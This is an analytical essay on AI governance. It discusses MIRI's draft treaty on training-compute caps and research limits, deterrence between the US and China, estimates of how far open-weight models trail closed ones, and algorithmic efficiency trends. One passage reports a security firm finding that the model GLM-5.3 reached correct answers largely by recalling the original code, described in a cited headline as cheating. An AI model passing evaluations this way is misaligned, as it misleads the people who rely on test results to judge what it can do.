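Like the case that controls are futile, this argument starts from the premise that followers catch up quickly. That premise shows that one country's limits are too narrow, but not that governments could agree on wider ones or enforce them. Some goals, such as giving hospitals six months to patch their systems, don't require a treaty.

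### MIRI's caps and chip register

MIRI's draft would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body under the council would run inspections and propose changes to the rules.

Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal everywhere. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to submit their code and data and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The cap would be 10²³ for further training of existing models, many of which have public weights that nobody can recall.

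These caps are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as they would allow, and training GPT-4 took roughly twenty times as much. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

Governments would also have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Larger clusters would reach those totals sooner, so inspectors would register them first.

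| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Perhaps difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

This schedule conflicts with the draft treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to register every covered cluster. The slower schedule looks more realistic for small clusters.

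Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does, so slow cables would largely prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

### Why the draft also restricts research

Models improve through both more compute and better algorithms, and a cap on compute limits only the first. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, so a cap meant to hold capability steady has to fall just as fast. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower a cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Scher and colleagues see this need for consensus as protection against pressure to loosen the rules, but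 it would also let either country block a tightening.

A cap that keeps falling eventually reaches ordinary computers. If it starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and has to fall by a factor of g each year, the time until it reaches 10²², which a single H100 can do in about four months, is

years = log(100) / log(g)

At the present threefold rate, that is 4.2 years. If limits on research slowed progress to 20% a year (g = 1.2), it would be 25 years. Each factor of ten between the starting point and the dangerous level would add about two years at the threefold rate. A single discovery could also shorten the time by years. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of seven.

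The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on training across scattered clusters. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list.

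DeepSeek-R1 shows why the list matters. R1's own training took about 41,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP if the chips ran as fast as they had when training V3. If V3 had existed before the agreement, that would have been half the limit on further training, though the R1-Zero prototype would have slightly exceeded the limit. The compute limit would barely have hindered R1, but inspectors could have refused it for using a new method. The draft also covers publication, because other developers could use the method once DeepSeek had published it.

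The draft is weaker on models whose weights are already public. It has no general ban on releasing weights and relies mostly on nobody training a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also need more invasive measures to control the running of models. GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox suggest that open models are already dangerous in at least one field, though far from catastrophic.

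The register of chips would help a little here. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and Kimi K3's weights would take up 1,400 even at four bits per parameter, so anyone running K3 entirely on AI chips would normally need a registered cluster. But V3, at eight bits per parameter, would fit in about half the memory permitted without registration.

### Deterrence between rivals, denial to everyone else

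*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025; last revised in April 2025) proposes the plan that Toner criticised, which would instead let the great powers go on developing AI and deny dangerous capabilities only to terrorists and other rogue actors. The paper calls tracking chips "compute security" and protecting model weights "information security". A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of the whole training run without needing the chips used for it.

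Neither measure helps if a developer publishes its weights. Even if American laboratories guarded their weights perfectly, a terrorist could still download a Chinese model of similar ability. Keeping such a model from terrorists would require every country able to build one to restrict its release.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between the great powers. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think such sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this situation.

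IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China acts to prevent that, and the United States backs down to avoid a world war. Fast diffusion makes the first step less certain. If China expects to catch up in six months, it has less reason to risk a war, unless it thinks a six-month lead in superintelligence would be decisive.

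Deterrence also requires each side to see how close the other is to superintelligence, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is difficult. R1's reinforcement learning used 512 chips for less than two weeks, and no satellite would have detected it. Better information security makes the problem worse, because measures that protect a laboratory from theft also hinder the foreign spies on whom deterrence depends.

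### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Both proposals borrow from nuclear nonproliferation, and the comparison works best for large clusters. Few countries can enrich uranium, and few companies can make advanced AI chips. Both activities need large industrial sites that inspectors can watch. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using about 1,400 cameras, so continuous monitoring of data centres is plausible.

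The comparison fails once a model exists, because people can copy weights but not uranium. Toner made the comparison to point out another difference, that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink every year. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. If that amount fell threefold a year, as the compute needed to train a model of a given capability does, it would be under a kilogram after three years.

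The two regimes also bind different countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while the rest agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. MIRI's draft would offer other countries access to monitored chips on similar terms, but the leading powers would also have to accept the limits. That would close a gap left by American export controls, which do not limit what American companies train at home.

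The nuclear treaty has had some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. The world has survived these, and most countries still have no nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one failure, so their regime would have to work better than the nuclear treaty it is modeled on. A regime that only had to keep dangerous AI rare could tolerate some cheating.

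### Whether inspectors could verify the limits

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is feasible here because few people do the work that matters. They put the number at perhaps 5,000 at the top AI companies, of whom only hundreds may be critical. Governments could interview these people, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

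But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an alternative to today's methods. Counting researchers will also be less useful if AI models do the research. Governments would then have to monitor what people use models for, which is harder than detecting a new training run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought models were not obviously good enough for this to matter, but models have improved a great deal since.

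The cited precedents for secrecy are mixed. A 1946 American law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy was constitutional. The United States treated encryption as a munition until 1996, but it spread anyway.

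Inspections of suspicious sites would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. At first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself, and the other would have to rely on its own spies and satellites.

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors could verify limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

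Scher and colleagues defend intrusive inspections by arguing that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence, which would threaten freedom more than inspectors would. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has little reason to accept inspections to avoid that risk.

### Whether governments would agree

Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this in the abstract of the conference version, published the day before Kimi K3 launched. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still refers readers to the November 2025 text.

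American and Chinese leaders have agreed on much less. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments planned a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought this might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, partly because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). MIRI's suggested path to a treaty begins with declarations and information-sharing of this kind, and adds caps and inspections several stages later.

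Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to bring China to a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. On this view, export controls could be useful as a bargaining chip even if they do little to widen China's lag.

MIRI's draft may not meet Salib's condition. The United States and China would face the same training cap, but the United States would start with far more chips for running models. The draft would also restrict research on better chips and let the United States veto sales of chipmaking equipment to China. China could reasonably see these terms as keeping it in second place permanently. The United States, in turn, would give up its lead in models.

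Supporters of an agreement expect attitudes to change as leaders understand the danger better. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, points to former enemies that formed military alliances against an urgent common threat. But those governments could see the threat, whereas many governments today doubt that superintelligence is one. Public concern may help. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but that doesn't mean they would want Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

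Some countries would probably refuse to join. The draft would deny them chips and, as a last resort, allow members to sabotage or bomb non-members' data centres. Members could leave with a year's notice, but they would first have to surrender or disable their large clusters, and it is hard to see who could make the United States or China do that.

### How long an agreement would have to last

Supporters answer some of these objections by saying the regime need last only until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have a record of several years of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and broadly agree that their methods work. They also want controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development.

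They think this could take decades, and that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. By the formula above, a falling cap would reach 10²² FLOP in five years if algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, which is only a little slower than the present rate. The cap would last twenty years only if algorithms improved by less than about 26% a year. A short agreement could therefore rely mainly on counting chips, but a long one would depend on the limits on research, which are the hardest part to verify.

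## How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

All four cases depend on an estimate of how far behind the followers are, and estimates range from two months to more than a year. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but most of it probably comes from how people measure, because the same model can look two months behind on one set of tests and seven months behind on another.

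### How to calculate a lag

A follower's lag is the time between the date a leading model first reached a given score on a benchmark and the date a follower first reached it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On several benchmarks, o1-preview was the first closed model to reach certain scores and R1 was the first open-weight model to reach them, so the lag at those scores was 130 days, or 4.3 months. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) uses this pair as its example and repeats the calculation on 17 benchmarks, usually at every fifth percentage point, which gives about 110 lags.

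On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points on the Progress Index, a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, which was 31 fewer. To convert this gap into time, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first closed model to have reached 337 points and found Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 93 days earlier.

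The lag depends on which date counts as a model's release and on when the lag is measured. Raschka dates K3.1 Pro from 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, which gives a lag of 64 days at release. Counting from the announcement on 24 October would give 53. After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model, which is how 64 days became 93. Averages over all days are therefore higher than figures for release days. If a follower releases a new best model every four months, and each is two months behind at release, its lag grows from two months to six between releases and averages four.

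A lag can describe either of two dates. The 4.3-month gap between o1-preview and R1 is the forward-looking lag for September 2024, meaning the time followers would need to match what the leader had just achieved. It is also the backward-looking lag for January 2025, meaning the time since the leader had reached the level the follower had just reached.

Governments and defenders mostly want the forward-looking lag. When Anthropic announced Mythos, for example, they needed to know how soon anyone could download a similar model. But nobody can calculate an unbiased average of this lag for recent models, because followers have not yet matched many of them. Any closed model from the past three months that followers have already matched took them less than three months to match. Averaging only these models would make the lag seem to shrink even if nothing had changed. Ihle and colleagues avoid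 this bias by using the backward-looking lag, which leaves out any score that no follower has reached.

### Turning many tests into one score

A single benchmark is a poor basis for estimating how far one model lags behind another, so most estimates combine several. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

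Open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score for each sample. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

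Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. The confidence interval around K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap between open and closed models. Comparing models within the same random sample removes some, but not all, of that uncertainty.

CAISI, the American testing institute, uses a simple version of item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and

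probability that model i solves task j = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and its chance of success approaches 100% the more its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, then rescales ability so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

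In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed about as well as GPT-5, a model then about eight months old. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

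This method has the advantage that tasks nearly every model can solve have little effect on the result. But using a single ability score requires assuming that tasks which are hard for one model are hard for all of them. V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests but far behind on hacking, so its estimated lag depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI weighted five subjects equally.

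### The main estimates

Several groups have also measured the lag for hacking alone. AISI used short tasks and simulated attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI limited to cyber tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, which rated models on 291 tasks by how long each would take a person.

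Mozilla, which makes Firefox and advocates for open models, did a similar analysis of general ability. It used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware reported the result under the headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Source | Date or period | Followers | Method | Lag in months |
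|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese models | ECI, scores within one point count as equal | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Open models | ECI | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open models | ECI, statistical match | 4 on average (6 if strict) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Item response model | 8 |
| Ihle and colleagues | 2026 | Open models | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
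| Ihle and colleagues | 2026 | Open models | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Open models, cyber | Internal cyber tests | 6–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open models, cyber | Short tasks and long attacks | 4–7 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | 2026 | Open models, cyber | Length of task | 5.7 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open models | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | Cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 |
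| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3 (2 at release) |

Epoch found that Chinese models trailed the frontier by an average of seven months and open models by three over almost the same years, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open. Part of the difference comes from 2023 and early 2024, when the best open models often came from outside China, notably from Meta. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Ihle and colleagues found that counting only Chinese models made little difference to the lag after July 2024 but made it notably longer before that.

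The way Epoch matches models probably explains much of the rest. In early 2026 the average gap was 8 ECI points. Epoch puts the frontier's rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so the gap should have been worth

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

The direct match gave a gap of four months. Requiring a strictly higher score raises it to six, and the difference between six and seven may arise because the frontier moves in jumps instead of along a smooth line. The four-month figure measures how far back the closed model's advantage stops being statistically clear, so noisier scores would shorten it even if the models were no closer. Six or seven months is therefore the better estimate of the typical gap on Epoch's scale, and four is a cautious minimum.

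### Why the estimates disagree

Even for a single model, estimates of the lag range from two months or less to nearly seven. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, which would make it at most two months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it to GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's main index, a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it equal to a model four months older at hacking, and to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability. On AISI's long simulated attacks, it was nearly seven months behind.

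Developers' own scores are the least reliable. DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro implied that it was about two months behind American models, while CAISI estimated eight months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI committed to its set before seeing any results. V4 Pro was furthest behind on tests that DeepSeek did not report.

Some of those tests were private. Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also train on tasks that closely resemble them. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 Pro solved 74% and Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test that asks a model to rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on the public test and 42% on the private one.

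Artificial Analysis's index shows the same thing on a larger scale. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests, so that 60% of the index came from tests with private questions or answers. This change widened the gap between the leader and the best open model from 3 points to 12. The new tests were also harder and covered different skills, so secrecy was not the only cause. K3.1 Pro still beat every other model on one programming test, but it scored 37% to the leader's 68% on a set of difficult academic questions.

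When the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Remembering test material shortens the measured lag only if it helps the trailing models more than the leading ones.

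Some private tests may overstate the gap. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The puzzles in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, pass through closed developers' servers whenever somebody tests their models. Ihle and colleagues include both tests and acknowledge that this may make their estimate of eight to ten months too high. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 check where the scores on all 17 benchmarks came from. Only six benchmarks had a single independent evaluator who ran every model the same way.

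Poor hosting can also make open models look worse than they are. People who run private tests often avoid a Chinese developer's own service to keep their questions secret, and the other companies they use to host the model sometimes introduce faults that lower its scores. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developer's published results. It still found lags of six and eight months, so bad hosting cannot be the whole reason open models do worse on private tests. Scores also depend on details such as the prompt. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out one that Zhipu recommends.

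The lag also varies with the kind of task. AISI found a longer lag on long attacks than on short tasks, but it considers the long-attack result weaker evidence because it had fewer long tests. It also could not tell whether the model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that open models were also about seven months behind on its test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. But longer tasks do not always produce longer lags, since Mozilla's estimate also depends on long tasks and is only 4.4 months.

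The gap between open and closed models may be wider in ordinary work than on any benchmark. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that Kimi K3 might beat Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but that their firm, SemiAnalysis, still preferred Fable for daily use. They attributed this largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to Anthropic's better software around the model. Interconnects suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their many users. Ihle and colleagues also guess that the lag is longer on real work than on private tests, though they say their data provide little evidence on this.

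### Models that laboratories have not released

All of these estimates date models from their release. If two developers wait for different lengths of time between finishing a model and releasing it, the public lag is wrong by the difference:

lag between finished models = public lag + leader's wait − follower's wait

Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5 to the public. If a Chinese developer waited only 30 days with a comparable model, the lag between the public releases would be 84 days shorter than the lag between the dates the two developers finished training. Those 84 days are almost as long as Raschka's whole estimate of the lag for December.

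But OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, nearly twice as long, so such delays are a poor explanation for any recent narrowing of the gap.

Release dates are often the right ones to use when assessing danger to the public, because people outside a company cannot download or rent a model it has not released. The date when a laboratory could first use the model matters more for competition between states.

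### Whether the lag is shrinking

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the starting date. On yaroslavvb's chart, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Ihle and colleagues find that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests.

Those two starting points are less than a month apart. V3 reached the level of Claude 3 Opus, which was released in early 2024, whereas R1 was released only 4.3 months after o1-preview. A trend line that starts with V3 slopes down, while one that starts with R1 can easily slope up.

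Cloutier and colleagues try to avoid this by dividing the record into eras and measuring how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. They find that the time halves from one era to the next. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up on reasoning, from o1-preview to an updated R1, and 4.8 months to catch up on carrying out long tasks on a computer, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6.

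This is a forward-looking lag, and it depends on which models one picks. On their tests, the original R1 did not match o1-preview, though it did on several of the tests used by Ihle and colleagues. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5, and open models took six months to match it. If GPT-5.2 were used as the leader of the latest era, the lag would have fallen by about 30% rather than by half. Either way, three eras are too few to establish a trend.

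The clearest sign of narrowing is the fall in AISI's cyber range since 2025. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had just made, though an executive quoted in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* concluded that "soon there won't be a gap at all". Barry's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests that the narrowing had at least stopped, but he used different tests, so the two figures do not show that the lag grew again.

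Open models' lag on Artificial Analysis's index had been falling since the summer of 2024. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to that lag, and the line reached zero on 3 December, a date that has now passed. Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, a company that sells services for running AI models, but he did not take the forecast seriously. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate tests, he got an almost flat line at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it had risen moderately.

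By Raschka's measurement, the lag was 93 days on 3 December. He used a different index from the same company, but the forecast fit the original index no better. A few weeks earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the original index and K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Dborin's projection of a constant lag was more accurate than his projection of a shrinking one, though it was nearly two months too high.

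Mozilla's figures invite the same kind of extrapolation. They have the length of task that open models can handle doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both rates held, open models would draw level after

(4.4 / 5.5) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

or around the end of July 2027. Dborin's experience is a reason not to put much weight on that date. In the other direction, Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could grow to nine months as Washington restricts rented computing power and American companies block distillation.

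Epoch's averages of three months and four months are weak evidence that the lag has grown, though they are sometimes cited as a rise. The first covers nearly three years and the second covers five months, and a single short period could easily differ from a long average by a month. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that an unofficial early estimate of the model's ECI put it exactly on the existing Chinese trend, although many people took it for a leap. He guessed that it was about six months behind overall, while Raschka's index has it 95 days behind at release.

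On balance, the general lag has fluctuated since early 2025 without a clear trend, though the coding lag has probably shrunk. Even if the lag in months holds steady, the gap in capability can grow if frontier progress speeds up, which is what Mowshowitz meant by "the months are denser now".

### What each side picks, and what would settle it

People who think controls are futile tend to cite the smallest estimates of the gap, such as Asia Society's two to three months or the 3-point difference on the old Artificial Analysis index. These estimates come mostly from public tests, or from the days just after a strong Chinese release. They are good evidence that followers soon do well on familiar kinds of work, but weaker evidence that followers have matched the leaders in general.

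Defenders of the controls can point to CAISI's eight-month figure and to the private benchmarks. The growth in the lag since R1 is also the best support for Amodei's forecast that R1's success would be short-lived. But measuring from R1 favors that argument, and the early data include many scores that developers reported themselves.

Those who want to buy time usually cite the cyber lags, which are closest to the danger they care about. They still need the forward-looking lag, and an index may not supply it, because a follower can cross a dangerous threshold while its average score is still well below the leader's. Fasano and colleagues put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos for building complete attacks, yet on Barry's index it was six to seven months behind. That lag, counted back from GLM-5.3's August release, puts it level with closed models from before Mythos.

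Supporters of an international agreement need to know how long followers would take to catch up if the leaders stopped. MIRI estimates six months if only the United States paused. The time is roughly the gap divided by the followers' rate of progress. With a gap of 8 ECI points and progress of 14 points a year, catching up would take about seven months, or longer if the followers depend on the leaders for ideas and training data.

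Better measurement could narrow these disagreements. The most useful step would be for one independent evaluator to test every record-setting open and closed model since 2024 on the same set of private tasks, run on its own servers. This would show whether the lag has grown since R1. CAISI's work comes closest, but most of its tests are public. For specific dangers, an evaluator could define a milestone in advance, such as completing a particular kind of attack, and measure how long trailing models take to reach it.

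Another candidate is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published figures for its models in November 2026, including one for an unreleased model, and proposed the measure for comparing developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports the idea but points out that perplexity covers only the first, largest stage of training, and that scores are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 from almost three years earlier, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The narrow focus could still be an advantage for judging chip controls, because a chip shortage should hurt the first stage most. Mowshowitz thought K3 was further behind in that stage than in its later training.

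None of this would show how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls, but Amazon, which can buy any chips it likes, offers one comparison. It released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at release, compared with 64 days for K3.1 Pro. This is evidence against the view that access to chips decides who gets close to the frontier. But it is only one model, and Amazon may not have been trying to match the frontier with a model it gives away.

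## Whether efficiency gains favour followers or leaders

Chinese developers have stayed within roughly half a year of the frontier with a fraction of the leaders' computing power. One reason is that reaching any given level of capability takes less and less computing power. These efficiency gains help followers catch up, but they also let the leaders do more with their larger clusters. The length of the lag depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves and who can use the improvements.

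### How fast training gets cheaper

Compute efficiency is the performance a developer gets per dollar of training. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) trace its growth to better hardware, which provides more operations per dollar, and better algorithms, which reach the same performance with fewer operations. Together they cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

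*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that hardware improvements provide about 1.5 times more compute per dollar each year, a rate that has held for six decades. Software improves faster, but nobody has measured it well. The familiar estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 90% interval for the halving time ran from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold.

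That work covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and its data end before reasoning models appeared. Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, based on frontier models that were not distilled from larger ones. Counting only the models that made the best use of their compute gives about ninefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute and estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall. In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence in an Epoch AI article, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and guessed tenfold for all stages of training combined.

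| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Frontier models, no distilled ones | 6-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, second method | Most efficient models | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, most efficient models | 16- to 60-fold |
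| Ho's best guess | All training, early 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The range of estimates is wide because developers rarely disclose their training compute, so a trend line may be based on a handful of models. The 2024 work also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

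The highest rates of efficiency gain probably include some copying. When a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs, researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the reduction in compute looks like progress in software. These rates are therefore a fair guide to how little compute a follower needs to catch up, but they overstate how much the leader gains.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

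If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that the two designs differ enough to explain a gain that large. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few methods that help more as a developer uses more compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the second explanation by training small Transformers and removing later improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements changed efficiency less than twofold. All the tested changes, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for untested changes, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had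 estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

Scale seems to explain most of the difference. In these experiments, a Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend is extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the Transformer would be 352 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data multiplies efficiency by another 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain (2.1-fold a year) that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

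Someone with very little compute has therefore gained much less from better algorithms than the headline rates suggest. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, that gain may be only 20-fold over about a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. This is reassuring about lone individuals training dangerous models, but less so about Moonshot and DeepSeek, which train at scales where Transformers already work very well.

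It is also a reason to doubt that past rates of efficiency gain predict future ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if developers kept training the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, even though the design had not improved.

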